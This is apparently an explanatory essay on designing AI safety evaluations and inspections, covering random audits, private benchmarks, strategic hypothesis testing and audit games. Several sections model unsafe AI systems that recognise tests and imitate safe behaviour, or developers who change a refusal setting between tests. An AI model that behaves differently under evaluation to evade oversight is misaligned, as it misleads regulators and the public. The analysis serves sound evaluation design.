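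When tests are scarce, publishing a shortlist of areas and drawing the tests at random from it works better than either policy alone. With three tests and a shortlist of seven areas, each listed area has a 43% chance of being tested. The expected penalty for skipping an area is 2.14, so the developer does the work in all seven.

| Areas the regulator can test | Safe areas if the tests are secret and random | Safe areas if the regulator announces them | Safe areas with random tests from the best shortlist |
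|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 10 |

The number of areas in the longest list that works equals the number of tests times the penalty, divided by the cost of the work in one area. The drawback of a shortlist is that the developer knows it can ignore everything else, so the regulator should fill the list with the areas where failure would do the most harm. It also has to avoid adding areas later, since a longer list could lower the expected penalty in every area below the cost of the work.

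The EU's Code of Practice already names four main risk areas. In this example, publishing them does no harm as long as the AI Office can test enough of them, with a high enough penalty, to make the work worthwhile for developers in all four. The office should still keep secret which areas it will test in a given model, and how.

### Announced dates and surprise visits

The date of an inspection can also be secret or public. Suppose a developer has to monitor a released system for misuse, which costs €20 million a year. The developer can start or stop monitoring each month, and the penalty for getting caught not monitoring is €100 million. If the regulator visits every June, the developer monitors only in June and spends about €1.7 million.

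If each month has a one-in-twelve chance of a visit, a developer that stops monitoring faces an expected penalty of €8.3 million a month. It would save only €1.7 million a month by stopping, so it monitors all year. The regulator makes one visit a year on average in both cases, so making visits unpredictable adds almost nothing to inspection costs. A penalty of about €20 million would also be enough.

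The chance of a visit has to be the same every month. If the regulator promised exactly one surprise visit a year, the developer would monitor until the visit and then stop. If the visit were equally likely to fall in any month, the developer would monitor for six and a half months on average. An independent draw each month sometimes produces two visits in a year and sometimes none, which can look unfair or careless, but it leaves no safe period after a visit.

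Advance notice also removes the surprise, because a developer that gets a month's warning can wait for it before starting to monitor. The AI Office has to set a deadline when it requests access to a model, so a developer may have time to prepare. The Commission is considering outside evaluators with employee-like access. They would come closer to a surprise visit, because the developer wouldn't know what they would look at or when.

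Surprise matters much less for safety work that lasts. If a developer has to remove dangerous knowledge from a model before release and can't easily put it back, an announced test on the release date is nearly as good as one at a random time. The regulator should therefore save its surprise visits for duties that a firm can drop as soon as the inspector leaves, such as monitoring for misuse or guarding the model's weights.

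### Drawing AI benchmarks at random

Most AI benchmarks so far have been public. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues study what changes if the evaluator keeps its tasks private and draws from them at random. They are less concerned with leaked questions than with developers who know which kinds of task count and neglect the rest. This is reallocation, the form of adaptation that an evaluator can't detect by asking more questions of the same kind.

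In the model, society cares about a large set of tasks, some more than others. The evaluator and the developer each know some of these tasks, but not necessarily all. The evaluator announces how it will test, and the developer then builds the AI model it expects to score best.

A fixed, published test fails in this model because the developer optimises for the published tasks and gains nothing from doing well on any others. Truong and colleagues prove that if the evaluator doesn't know every task that matters, then for any fixed test there are possible circumstances in which a different AI model would have been better for society. The proof constructs an example by adding a very important untested task that the developer's AI model does badly on, but it doesn't show how likely these circumstances are.

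Suppose the evaluator keeps its collection of tasks secret and draws one at random. The developer then prepares for every task it thinks might be in the collection. Truong and colleagues prove that society's loss, compared with the best possible model, is at most 4B × TV. B is the most that any task's score can vary between models. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the developer's beliefs about the test are from the true importance of the tasks. It is 0 if the two match exactly and 1 if they don't overlap.

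For instance, suppose ten tasks matter equally, but the developer believes that the test will come from only eight of them, each equally likely. The distance is 0.2, so the bound is 0.8B. This is only slightly informative, because society can't lose more than B, the largest possible difference in score. The same argument works with 2B in place of 4B, because two models' scores on a task never differ by more than B, and this tightens the bound to 0.4B.

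Drawing test tasks at random helps because the developer doesn't know which dangers the regulator can test for. A developer that knows about a danger will work on it if it suspects that the regulator knows too, even if the regulator has never thought of the danger. A regulator with gaps in its tests therefore has a reason to hide the gaps as well as the questions. But random tasks don't help with a danger that neither side has thought of, or one that the developer is sure the regulator can't test for.

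### How a private test leaks

Regulators and leaderboards test repeatedly, and developers see some of the tests' contents. In the repeated version of the model, the evaluator draws k tasks each round, and the developer sees them afterwards and updates its beliefs. After t rounds, the developer has seen m = kt tasks. If N is the number of tasks that matter, the loss to society is at most 4B × m/(m + N).

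With 1,000 tasks and 10 drawn per round, the bound is 0.04B after the first round, 0.36B after the tenth, 0.992B after the 33rd and 1.015B after the 34th. The loss can't be more than B, so the bound stops being informative after 33 rounds, when the developer has seen 330 draws from the 1,000 tasks. With 2B in place of 4B, it remains informative for 99 rounds.

The proof behind both numbers allows for the worst case, in which the tasks the developer has seen are nothing like the ones that matter, so neither number is a forecast of when the test becomes useless. Leaks are harmful when the evaluator's collection of tasks is biased, because the developer learns what it can neglect. If the collection were a fair sample of what matters, a developer that learned exactly what was in it would learn to do the right things.

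The bound also assumes that the developer starts with accurate beliefs about which tasks matter, held as firmly as if they rested on N observations, here 1,000. If its beliefs were equally accurate but held only as firmly as if they rested on 100 observations, the developer would respond much faster to what it saw, and the bound would stop being informative after three rounds.

Drawing fewer tasks slows the leak but makes the score noisier. The variance of an average over k tasks is roughly σ²/k, where σ² is the variance of scores across tasks. The table is for a system that passes about half the tasks, so σ is 0.5, and N is still 1,000.

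| Tasks drawn per round | Typical error in the score (percentage points) | Rounds for which the 4B bound is informative | Rounds with 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 333 | 999 |
| 10 | 16 | 33 | 99 |
| 50 | 7 | 6 | 19 |
| 100 | 5 | 3 | 9 |

A regulator could hardly ban a system over a score with a typical error of 16 points. If it draws 100 tasks per round, the score is far more precise, but after ten rounds the developer has seen as many tasks as the collection contains.

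The evaluator can counter developers' anticipation by continuing to change the test. In a further version of the model, the evaluator finds a gap in the test's coverage before each round, for instance from incident reports or an audit, and shifts a share ρ of the test's weight to the missing tasks. What developers learned earlier then goes out of date. Truong and colleagues show that society's loss eventually falls to a floor, which depends on how broadly each correction covers the missing tasks.

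They also give a formula for the number of tasks to draw, which minimises the sum of noise and the long-run loss from leaks: k = σρN/(√(ρN) − σ). With N = 1,000, σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, the best number is about 5. Ten tasks per round is best only if the evaluator shifts about 40% of the test's weight each round (ρ ≈ 0.4). The formula gives noise and leakage equal importance, which a regulator might not. It is also only a rough guide. In one of their simulations it gave about 10 tasks when the best number was 3, and in another it gave about 12 when the best was 34, although in the second the losses were similar over a wide range.

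### The experiment with MMLU-Pro

Truong and colleagues tested the theory in a simulation based on the answers of 48 AI models to 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a public benchmark of difficult questions. They fitted a statistical model that explains the scores by eight underlying skills and used it to build a collection of 400 tasks. The simulated evaluator knew 90 of these tasks, which together required only four of the skills. The simulated developer had a fixed amount of capacity to divide among the eight skills.

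If the evaluator published its tasks, the developer concentrated on the evaluator's four skills, and publishing more tasks didn't help. If the evaluator drew tasks at random, a developer that knew about all eight skills and practised on enough tasks came close to the best possible model for society, but one that knew only the evaluator's four skills had no reason to work on the others.

They then ran the repeated game for 200 rounds. When the evaluator never corrected its coverage, the loss grew over time, and it grew faster when more tasks were drawn per round. With corrections, the loss rose at first and then fell. The total loss over the 200 rounds was at least eighty times higher for the worst combination of k and ρ than for the best. The worst combination was to reveal many tasks and update rarely, and Truong and colleagues say many benchmarks work this way by default.

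The data came from real models, but the developer's behaviour came from the theory, so the experiment shows how the theory's parts interact and not how companies respond. The simulated developer improves on whatever it practises, but it can't fake a result or recognise a test. Private, random tasks reduce reallocation and stop developers from training on the exact questions, but they don't help against a system that recognises when it is being tested.

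The correction step may also be harder in practice than in the simulation. Truong and colleagues point out that HELM, a well-known collection of AI benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds each year. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) adds that replacement gets more expensive as AI systems improve, because writing a question that still challenges them takes scarce expert judgement. The regulator's saving from secrecy may therefore shrink over time even if φ stays the same.

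Private questions can also steer developers in the wrong direction if they emphasise different things from the public ones. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of AI companies, customers and benchmarks, with language models making the strategic decisions. Switching from public to private benchmarks moved scores closer to user satisfaction on most benchmarks but further from it on a few, depending on which abilities the private questions gave more credit for. This is a single stylised simulation, but it suggests a regulator should check a private test against real outcomes before relying on it.

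### Publishing the procedure

A regulator can keep some parts of a test secret and publish others. *The Benchmark Ceiling* separates the questions from the procedure. Publishing the questions speeds up gaming, but publishing how the evaluator writes, draws and scores them can improve accountability without exposing any question in use. A regulator could announce its risk areas, its pass mark and the odds of a visit, and release questions once it has retired them.

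A developer that fails may want to know why. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private benchmarks can make an evaluator harder to audit. But their leakage calculation already assumes that developers see every task after the round in which the evaluator used it. In their model, then, the regulator can show a failed developer the tasks behind the verdict, and let it challenge them, without leaking more than the bound already allows for.

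## How precise an evaluation should be

A secret test can still give a wrong result by chance, because an unsafe system may behave well on the questions the regulator happens to draw, or a safe one may behave badly. Running more trials makes these errors rarer, but it may not reduce false passes caused by evasion.

Suppose a regulator repeatedly tries to get dangerous help from a system, and that a safe system helps in 1% of trials and an unsafe one in 2%. If the regulator runs 2,050 trials and passes any system that helps no more than 26 times, a safe system passes about 90% of the time and an unsafe one about 1% of the time. But if the unsafe system recognises the test and behaves like the safe one, it also passes about 90% of the time. Running two million trials wouldn't change this if the pass mark were set so that a safe system still passed 90% of the time.

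When the unsafe system only partly evades the evaluation, more trials can still help detect it. If it gives dangerous help in 1.5% of trials under test, it passes about 21% of the time. Bringing its pass rate back down to 1% takes about 6,730 trials, more than three times the original number.

### Which developers apply

A developer that knows its system is unsafe will still apply for approval if the false-pass rate times the revenue from approval is more than the cost of applying. The false-pass rate a regulator needs therefore depends on how much approval is worth. If applying costs €1 million and approval brings in €100 million, the rate has to stay below 1% to deter the developer. If approval brings in €10 billion, the rate has to stay below 0.01%.

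The table shows how many trials this takes if the regulator also wants to fail no more than one safe system in ten. The figures use the normal approximation, which is rough for events this rare.

| Revenue from approval (€ million) | Highest false-pass rate that keeps unsafe systems away | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2,050 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3,140 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 4,200 |

Each tenfold increase in revenue adds about 1,100 trials, so a hundredfold increase only doubles the testing. The regulator could also reach 0.01% with the original 2,050 trials by moving the pass mark, but then about three-quarters of safe systems would fail.

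In the enforcement example, a detection probability of 0.2 was enough to deter the developer, because getting caught cost it €100 million. Here a developer that fails loses only the €1 million it spent on applying, so the test has to catch at least 99% of unsafe systems. A penalty for failing could allow a much less precise test. With revenue of €10 billion, a €100 million penalty would raise the highest acceptable false-pass rate from 0.01% to 1%, which halves the number of trials. Developers of safe systems would also have to pay it one time in ten, but an expected loss of €10 million would hardly discourage a developer that could earn €10 billion.

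Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, describe the same problem in drug approval. A trial costs $10 million, and an ineffective drug passes 5% of the time while an effective one passes 80% of the time. If approval brings in $100 million, a company that knows its drug doesn't work expects to lose $5 million by running the trial. If approval brings in $1 billion, the company expects to gain $40 million from the same trial. If companies then tested 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would be ineffective.

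### Rewards that grow with the evidence

Bates and colleagues let the regulator cap what the company may earn and raise the cap as the evidence gets stronger, instead of setting a single pass mark. They use e-values, measures of evidence that average at most 1 when the product is bad. If the cap is the cost of the trial multiplied by an e-value, a company with a bad product can't expect to make a profit. They prove that every scheme that deters such companies has this form.

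In the AI example, the cap could start at €1 million, the cost of applying. Each trial in which the system gives dangerous help halves the cap, and each trial in which it doesn't raises the cap by about 1%. For a system that gives dangerous help in 2% of trials, these changes cancel out on average, so its developer can't expect a profit. After 2,000 trials, a safe system that gave dangerous help 20 times would have a cap of about €512 million, while an unsafe one that gave it 40 times would have a cap of about €400. An AI regulator would find it hard to cap a developer's revenue, but it could perhaps limit the number of users and raise the limit as evidence comes in.

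Keeping a running total of the evidence also lets the regulator stop testing early. It could pass a system once the cap has grown 90-fold and fail it once the cap has fallen to a tenth of its starting value. By a standard approximation, it would then pass about 1% of unsafe systems and fail about 10% of safe ones, using on average about 1,200 trials for a safe system and 600 for an unsafe one, instead of 2,050 for either.

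Bates and colleagues assume that the company knows how good its product is and can't secretly influence the evidence, which rules out evasion. Their guarantee still holds if companies are risk-averse, because risk aversion makes those with bad products even less willing to apply, but it may also deter some companies with good products.

### When a stricter test only keeps out good products

In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) ask how strict the regulator should be when it cares about both false passes and false fails. They count a good product as a false fail if its company never applies. In their model, the company also chooses how many patients to enrol, and each patient adds to the cost.

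They find a critical false-pass rate, at which a company whose product is only as good as existing ones would break even by applying. This rate equals the cost of the smallest permitted trial divided by the revenue from approval. At any stricter standard, only companies with better products apply, so there are no false passes to prevent. Making the test stricter still can only fail more good products or discourage companies from submitting them. The best standard is therefore never stricter than the critical rate, whatever the mix of products and however much the regulator dislikes false passes.

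A regulator might not notice that it had gone too far, because it sees only the products that companies submit. Hossain and colleagues show that relaxing the standard can raise the failure rate among submitted good products, because companies whose products are only slightly better than existing ones start to apply and often fail. The regulator could then conclude that relaxing the standard was a mistake, even though more good products are passing.

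They also compare the critical rate with the US Food and Drug Administration's usual 5% standard. Using rough public figures for cancer drugs, heart drugs and vaccines, they find that 5% is about right for a drug with median revenue. For a cancer drug that earns about $5 billion, the critical rate is between 10% and 20%, so the 5% standard may be keeping out effective drugs that earn less.

This comparison may make 5% look better than it is. The fixed costs include research, much of which a company has already paid for by the time it decides whether to run a final trial. If only a fifth of the fixed cost were still to come, the right standard would be close to 1% rather than 5%. Likewise, an AI developer is deterred only by what it has to spend on the application itself, which may be tiny compared with what it has already spent on training the model.

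The critical rate also assumes that companies know how good their products are. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024) drop this assumption in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* and allow for risk-averse companies and uncertain rewards. They credit Tetenov (2016) with the original result, which limits the false-pass rate by comparing the cost of a trial with the profit from approval. Their own result limits the share of approvals that go to bad products, since only a company confident enough in its product will pay to apply.

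In the AI example with revenue of €100 million, suppose the regulator sets a false-pass rate of 0.5%, half the critical rate that keeps out developers that know their systems are unsafe. A developer that thinks its system is 99% likely to be unsafe still expects to earn about €1.4 million by applying, which is more than the €1 million cost. If every applicant were like this, about 35% of approvals would go to unsafe systems. At a false-pass rate of 0.1%, this developer doesn't apply, and at most about a tenth of approvals can go to unsafe systems. Lowering the false-pass rate below the critical rate therefore has no benefit if developers know their systems well, but can be valuable if they don't. Developers of new AI systems often find out about dangerous abilities only by testing, so the regulator will probably need the stricter rate.

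### Requirements that a test can't fully enforce

A regulator may set several requirements and fail a system that misses any of them. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* shows that such a checklist can be impossible to enforce perfectly even if each requirement could be enforced perfectly on its own. Enforcement is perfect when all compliant developers enter the market and no others do.

The paper proves that this is possible only if the set of non-compliant results includes its boundary and any random mixture of non-compliant systems is also non-compliant. Suppose a rule allows dangerous answers to at most 5% of chemistry questions and at most 5% of hacking questions. One system gives dangerous answers to 8% of chemistry questions and to no hacking questions, and another does the reverse. Both are non-compliant, but a developer that owns both can send each question to one of them at random.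 The combination gives dangerous answers 4% of the time in each area, so it meets the rule.

The regulator rewards developers according to the evidence it sees. If that evidence is a single answer, the expected reward for the combination is the average of the expected rewards for the two systems. So if the combination's expected reward exceeds the entry fee, at least one of the two systems' expected rewards does too. The regulator must therefore either admit a non-compliant system or exclude a combination that meets the rule.

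The paper suggests two ways around this. The regulator can treat every mixture of non-compliant systems as non-compliant. This deters all non-compliant systems but also shuts out some compliant ones. Or it can replace the checklist with a limit on a weighted average, which it can enforce perfectly. In the example, a 3% limit on the average would shut out both systems and their combination, but it would let in a system that gave dangerous answers to 5.8% of the chemistry questions and none of the hacking questions.

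The averaging argument is weaker when the regulator runs many independent trials, because the regulator can then estimate each area separately and distinguish a rate of 8% from one of 4%. A large enough sample therefore avoids most of the problem.

### Tests that developers can falsify

*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) studies tests that can measure a product exactly if nobody interferes. Mistakes arise because the firm can pay to change what the test measures, as Volkswagen did, and a bigger change costs more.

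Suppose safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a system is safe if it scores at least 50. Approval is worth €100 million to the developer, and inflating the score costs €1.5 million a point. With a pass mark of 50, every unsafe system passes, because raising a score from 0 to 50 costs only €75 million. With a pass mark of 100, inflation is worthwhile for systems that would otherwise score above 33, so a third of the unsafe ones still pass.

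Perez-Richet and Skreta find that the best test keeps the high pass mark but gives lower scores some chance of approval. In the example, an honest score of 40 would pass 10% of the time. That chance is worth €10 million, the same amount the developer would have left if it spent €90 million on reaching 100, so it has no reason to inflate the score. Developers of safe systems that score below 100 are also indifferent between inflating their scores and not, but the result assumes that they inflate them and pass for certain.

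| Test | Share of safe systems that pass | Share of unsafe systems that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark of 50 | 100% | 100% |
| Pass mark of 100 | 100% | 33% |
| Pass mark of 100, with some chance of passing below it | 100% | 4% |

Perez-Richet and Skreta call score inflation by safe developers productive, because it raises their chance of approval without helping unsafe ones. They prove that the best test must lead safe developers to inflate their scores. If inflation is expensive enough, the regulator can avoid every mistake. At €4 million a point, for example, a pass mark of 75 is worth reaching for every developer of a safe system and for no developer of an unsafe one. If inflation costs nothing and nobody can see it, no test gives the regulator any information.

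This test is best for the regulator's decisions, but not necessarily for society. In the example, developers of safe systems spend an average of €37.5 million each to inflate their scores. Deliberately approving some unsafe systems would also be hard to justify if one of them could cause a catastrophe.

The regulator can do better if it can see how much falsification occurs, for instance by comparing behaviour under test with behaviour in ordinary use. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that it should then add results between a pass and a fail. Suppose a developer has 45 safe systems and 75 unsafe ones, disguising an unsafe system is free, and approving an unsafe system does as much harm as approving a safe one does good. If the test gives only passes and fails, the developer disguises 45 unsafe systems. Half the systems that pass are then unsafe, so the regulator gains nothing from testing.

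Now suppose the test gives a borderline result to 15 of the safe systems and 15 of the unsafe ones. Since the borderline group does no net harm, the regulator approves it. But if the developer disguises any unsafe systems, the borderline group becomes mostly unsafe, so the regulator rejects it. Disguising 45 systems would give the developer 30 more clear passes but lose it 30 borderline approvals, so it would gain nothing. If the developer disguises no systems, the regulator approves all 45 safe systems and 15 unsafe ones, for a net gain of 30 out of a possible 45.

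Perez-Richet and Skreta call this loss of value a devaluation of the signal. When systems are either safe or unsafe, the best test in their model has a continuous range of passing results and gives the regulator at least half of what perfect information would, even if disguise is free. The results have to be vague because a clear pass or fail for every system would leave the developer nothing to lose by cheating.

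### Why more testing can bring on imitation

A regulator can also test a system over time. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models a decision-maker reviewing something that is permanently good or bad. At any moment, the decision-maker can approve it, reject it or continue the review at a cost, but can't commit to future decisions. If it is bad, it can imitate a good one, at a cost for as long as the imitation lasts.

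In the model, the regulator has two kinds of test. A pass-only test looks for proof of safety, which only a system that behaves safely can produce. A fail-only test looks for proof of danger, which only a system that behaves unsafely can produce. Each test gives a result only occasionally, but does so more often when it is more intensive.

If a test is intensive enough, unsafe developers find it worthwhile to make their systems imitate safe ones. The results then no longer help the regulator tell safe systems from unsafe ones, so it can learn only from tests too weak to make imitation worthwhile.

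Suppose approval is worth €100 million to the developer, rejection costs it €100 million, and imitation costs €5 million a month. A developer with an unsafe system expects rejection eventually, but a later loss matters less to it than a sooner one. Say its position is worth −€80 million if it expects rejection soon and −€20 million if it expects a long wait.

| Value of the developer's position (€ million) | Highest monthly chance of a pass in a pass-only test | Highest monthly chance of a fail in a fail-only test |
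|---|---|---|
| −80 | 2.8% | 25% |
| −20 | 4.2% | 6.3% |

Each limit equals the monthly cost of imitation divided by what the developer would lose from a fail or gain from a pass. A developer that expects rejection soon has little to lose from a fail, so the regulator can search intensively for proof of danger without driving it to imitate. As the developer's prospects improve, it has more to lose from a fail and less to gain from a pass, so the limit on fail-only testing tightens and the limit on pass-only testing loosens.

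In equilibrium, the regulator runs only one kind of test at a time, except at one level of confidence, the resting point, where it runs both at the same rate. If imitation is costly and review is cheap, it uses fail-only tests when it has doubts about a system and pass-only tests when it is fairly confident. A month of fail-only tests without a fail raises its confidence, and a month of pass-only tests without a pass lowers it, so its confidence drifts to the resting point and stays there until a test gives a result. A developer can't win approval by waiting, and every system that enters review eventually gets the right verdict. The regulator approves or rejects a system at once only if its initial confidence is high or low enough, and those decisions can be wrong.

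This accuracy takes time. At the resting point in the example, each test can run at only 2.5% a month, so a verdict takes 40 months on average. Suppose a safe system is worth €30 million to society and an unsafe one does €50 million of harm. Cetemen and Dilmé's formula then implies that review is worthwhile only if it costs less than about €0.47 million a month. If review costs more, the regulator should decide immediately, even though the decision will sometimes be wrong.

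The choice of test also determines which systems wait longer for a verdict. Pass-only tests give faster verdicts on safe systems and slower ones on unsafe systems, while fail-only tests do the opposite.

Higher revenue pushes the regulator in two directions. The regulator needs a lower false-pass rate to keep out developers that don't evade. But higher revenue also makes imitation more attractive, so the pass-only limit falls to about 0.05% a month if approval is worth €10 billion. The fail-only limit depends instead on the penalty and the expected delay, so a regulator may learn more about very profitable systems by looking for violations than by asking for proof of safety.

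If the regulator can commit to a policy, its best policy is instead to keep its tests at a constant intensity throughout the review. It could run a pass-only test until the system passes and never reject anything. In the example, the developer of an unsafe system then loses nothing by waiting, so the stake falls to the €100 million value of approval and the test can run at 5% a month. Safe systems get approval after 20 months on average. But an unsafe system stays under review forever, and the regulator must keep paying for tests long after it is almost certain that the system is unsafe.

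The other option is to run the most intensive fail-only test available, with a weak pass test alongside it. Unsafe systems fail quickly, so after a few months the regulator is nearly sure that any remaining system is safe, but it still has to withhold approval until the pass test gives a result. If it approved sooner, unsafe developers would imitate safe ones for those few months and be approved. A regulator under pressure to speed up approvals would find it hard to wait.

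Cetemen and Dilmé find that deliberately adding errors to a test doesn't help, which seems to contradict Perez-Richet and Skreta. The findings probably differ because a regulator with time can make test results less frequent and keep testing. In a one-off test, it can reduce the reward for cheating only by approving some unsafe systems or failing some safe ones.

The model doesn't let a developer make its system safer. It also assumes that the regulator must approve a system that passes and reject one that fails, which Cetemen and Dilmé acknowledge is a limited form of commitment.

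### Testing several requirements

When a system must meet two requirements, a regulator can test them together or one after the other. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (Qiu and Shan, 2025) illustrates the difference with banks, which must hold enough liquid assets and limit their borrowing. If the regulator tests liquidity first, a bank can buy liquid assets, then sell them to improve its leverage ratio before the next test. It can't do this if both tests happen at once.

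An AI developer might do something similar with refusals. Suppose a model passes a test on dangerous requests only if its refusal setting is at least 7, and a test on harmless requests only if the setting is at most 5. No single setting passes both tests, but a developer that can change the setting between tests can pass both.

This seems to favour testing everything together, and Qiu and Shan find that this is best when firms respond by actually improving. The tests should then match the true requirements, because a firm that passes both tests at once has met both requirements. Testing in a random order can work just as well under mild conditions, since a firm that doesn't know which test comes first may prepare for both.

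If firms only fake their results, however, the best approach is to test in a fixed order with pass marks stricter than the true requirements. Any procedure needs somewhat stricter pass marks, because otherwise unqualified firms just below the requirements could fake a pass. But strict pass marks also shut out qualified firms unless they fake too, and a fixed order makes faking easier for them. As in Perez-Richet and Skreta's model, the regulator raises the standard and relies on qualified firms to exaggerate.

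Qiu and Shan assume that the regulator puts avoiding unqualified firms before everything else and that firms can change what the regulator sees between tests. For most of their analysis, they also assume that the cost of a change depends only on its size. An AI regulator could prevent the simplest kind of change between tests by testing a fixed copy of the model. The order of the tests would then matter mainly for duties that a developer carries out over time, such as monitoring for misuse.

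The regulator also has to decide how much weight to give each requirement or question. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) models a developer that improves its system to raise its benchmark score but dislikes uncertain rewards. In the simplest case, with one question and one way to improve, the best weight is xw/(x + rs), where w is the value to society of a better result, x is how easily the developer can improve that result, s is the noise in the score, and r is the developer's dislike of risk.

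If w is 1 and r × s is 1, a question that is easy to improve on (x = 4) gets a weight of 0.8, and a harder one (x = 1) gets 0.5. Halving the noise raises society's gain by about 0.18 for the easy question and 0.08 for the hard one. Precision is therefore worth more when developers can improve more easily, and it is worth nothing if the result has no value to society.

Haupt and colleagues applied these ideas to OLMES, a standard set of AI benchmark questions. They valued each question using a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they wanted AI to automate or help with. Few questions, especially in mathematics, tested activities that workers wanted AI to improve. For about half of the questions, supervised fine-tuning, which means training on example answers, was the cheapest way to improve. An unweighted average would therefore steer developers towards that method. Questions written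 to trick AI models, such as those in the HellaSwag benchmark, gave noisier results than the rest.

These findings wouldn't transfer directly to safety tests. Workers' preferences leave out harm to other people, as Haupt and colleagues point out, and the measurements come from small models. The formula also treats every gain in score as a real improvement, so it would reward coaching. A safety regulator would have to replace workers' preferences with expected harm and give less weight to any question that developers could pass without making the system safer.

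### When more precision is wasted

The participation example shows where extra trials stop helping. Suppose the developer of an unsafe system pays €5 million for a disguise on top of the €1 million cost of applying, and approval is still worth €100 million. The disguise works completely with probability 1 − φ, in the notation of the enforcement model, and otherwise the system faces the test like any other. To make evasion unprofitable, the regulator must keep the evader's total chance of passing below 6%.

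| Chance that the disguise works | False-pass rate needed | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or less | 1% | 2,050 |
| 5.5% | 0.53% | 2,360 |
| 5.9% | 0.11% | 3,110 |
| 6% or more | none works | no number is enough |

If the disguise works 5% of the time or less, a test with a 1% false-pass rate already deters both open violators and evaders that know their systems are unsafe. If it works 6% of the time or more, evasion is worthwhile for the developer even if the test makes no random errors. Running another thousand trials changes the developer's decision only when the disguise's success rate is between 5% and 6%. A regulator that doesn't know which case applies should therefore try to find out how often disguises work, perhaps by paying a team to attempt some, before it pays for a more precise test.

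Higher revenue makes precision even less useful against evasion. If approval is worth €10 billion, a disguise that works once in 1,700 attempts makes evasion profitable. The regulator would do better to make disguise harder or failure more expensive. With revenue of €100 million, a €100 million penalty for failing would, with no extra trials, make evasion unprofitable unless the disguise worked more than half the time.

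## Dividing a fixed budget among developers and auditors

The calculations so far set a budget for one developer at a time. Most regulators instead get a single sum for the year and have to decide which developers and claims to check, and how much of the testing to leave to outside auditors or the developers themselves.

### One inspection, two developers

Suppose there are two developers and the budget pays for one inspection a year, which always finds a violation if there is one. Skipping the safety work saves the small developer €20 million and the large one €60 million. A violation by the small developer does €50 million of harm, and one by the large developer does €450 million. The penalty is €100 million for either developer.

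The regulator does better to announce each developer's odds of inspection and then draw at random, because if it announced which developer it would inspect, the other would violate. The small developer complies if its chance of inspection is at least 20%, and the large one if its chance is at least 60%.

| How the regulator sets the odds | Small developer's chance | Large developer's chance | Who violates | Harm (€ million) |
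|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 50% | 50% | large | 450 |
| In proportion to harm | 10% | 90% | small | 50 |
| In proportion to what each would save | 25% | 75% | nobody | 0 |

When one inspection is enough to deter both developers, only their temptation matters, not the difference in harm. The chances of inspection needed to deter each developer add up to 80%, so the regulator has some slack.

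When the budget is too small to deter every developer, the regulator should consider how much harm each violation would do. If the law caps the penalty at €70 million, deterring both developers requires a 29% chance of inspecting the small one and an 86% chance of inspecting the large one, which add up to more than one inspection. Deterring the large developer saves society €390 million (€450 million of harm minus €60 million of safety work) and deterring the small one saves €30 million, so the regulator should concentrate on the large one and let the small one violate. But the most harmful developer does not always come first. The 86% chance needed to deter the large developer could instead be divided among three small ones, which would deter all three and save €90 million. If the large developer's violation did only €140 million of harm, deterring it would save €80 million, and the regulator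 should inspect the small developers instead.

Computer scientists call this kind of problem an audit game. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) addresses cases such as a hospital checking whether employees look at patients' records without good reason. The auditor can check one of several targets and commits to a probability of checking each. The violator sees these probabilities and picks the target that suits it best. In the best solution, every target with some chance of an audit is exactly as attractive to the violator as the one it chooses, and the auditor ignores any less attractive target.

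Random audits can influence which violation a developer commits even when they can't prevent one. Suppose one developer owns both systems and plans to skip the work on one of them, and the penalty is only €50 million. Skipping the work on the large system saves €60 million, so it is profitable even if inspection is certain. If the regulator is equally likely to inspect either system, the developer expects to gain €35 million by skipping the work on the large one and to lose €5 million by skipping it on the small one, so it picks the large one. If the regulator inspects the large system 91% of the time and the small one 9%, the expected gains are €14.5 million and €15.5 million. The developer then skips the work on the small system, which causes €50 million of harm instead of €450 million.

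Blocki and colleagues also let the auditor choose the penalty, but they subtract more from its payoff the higher the penalty is. For example, a hospital that threatens heavy fines may make its staff fearful and less productive. The best penalty may therefore be below the maximum. As the penalty rises, the auditor's payoff can rise, fall and rise again, so a regulator that adjusted its fines in small steps might settle on a fine that isn't the best one.

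The budget is harder to divide when inspectors are specialised. In *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014), each inspector can check only some of the targets. If five systems need tests for biological risks and only two teams can run them, one system each, the five systems' probabilities of being tested can't add up to more than two, however many cybersecurity testers the regulator employs. Both papers are purely theoretical, and their main results are algorithms for finding nearly optimal inspection probabilities.

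### Checking what developers claim

A regulator can also divide its audits according to what developers say about themselves. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study an agency that pays applicants according to the category they claim and audits some of the claims under a policy it commits to in advance. When a policy could lead to several equilibria, Das, Yu and Zhang assume that the applicants settle on the one that is worst for the agency.

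Suppose there are 120 developers, 40 in each of three risk categories. Approval is worth €10 million to a developer in the high-risk category, €30 million in the medium-risk one and €40 million in the low-risk one, because the rules are lighter for lower-risk systems. A false claim costs the developer €100 million if an audit reveals it. With 12 audits, there is an equilibrium in which all 120 developers claim to be low-risk. Each has a 10% chance of being audited, so a dishonest developer expects €40 million minus €10 million, or €30 million. That is as much as a medium-risk developer would get by being honest, and more than a high-risk one would. Das and colleagues prove that below a budget threshold of this kind, no policy can rule out the equilibrium in which every developer claims the most valuable category, and that the auditor should then spend its whole budget on auditing those claims.

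With 20 audits, the regulator can get honest claims from everyone by auditing 12 of the 40 low-risk claims and 8 of the 40 medium-risk ones. It must also threaten to move all its audits to the low-risk claims if more than 40 developers make them. So it has to know how many developers belong in each category.

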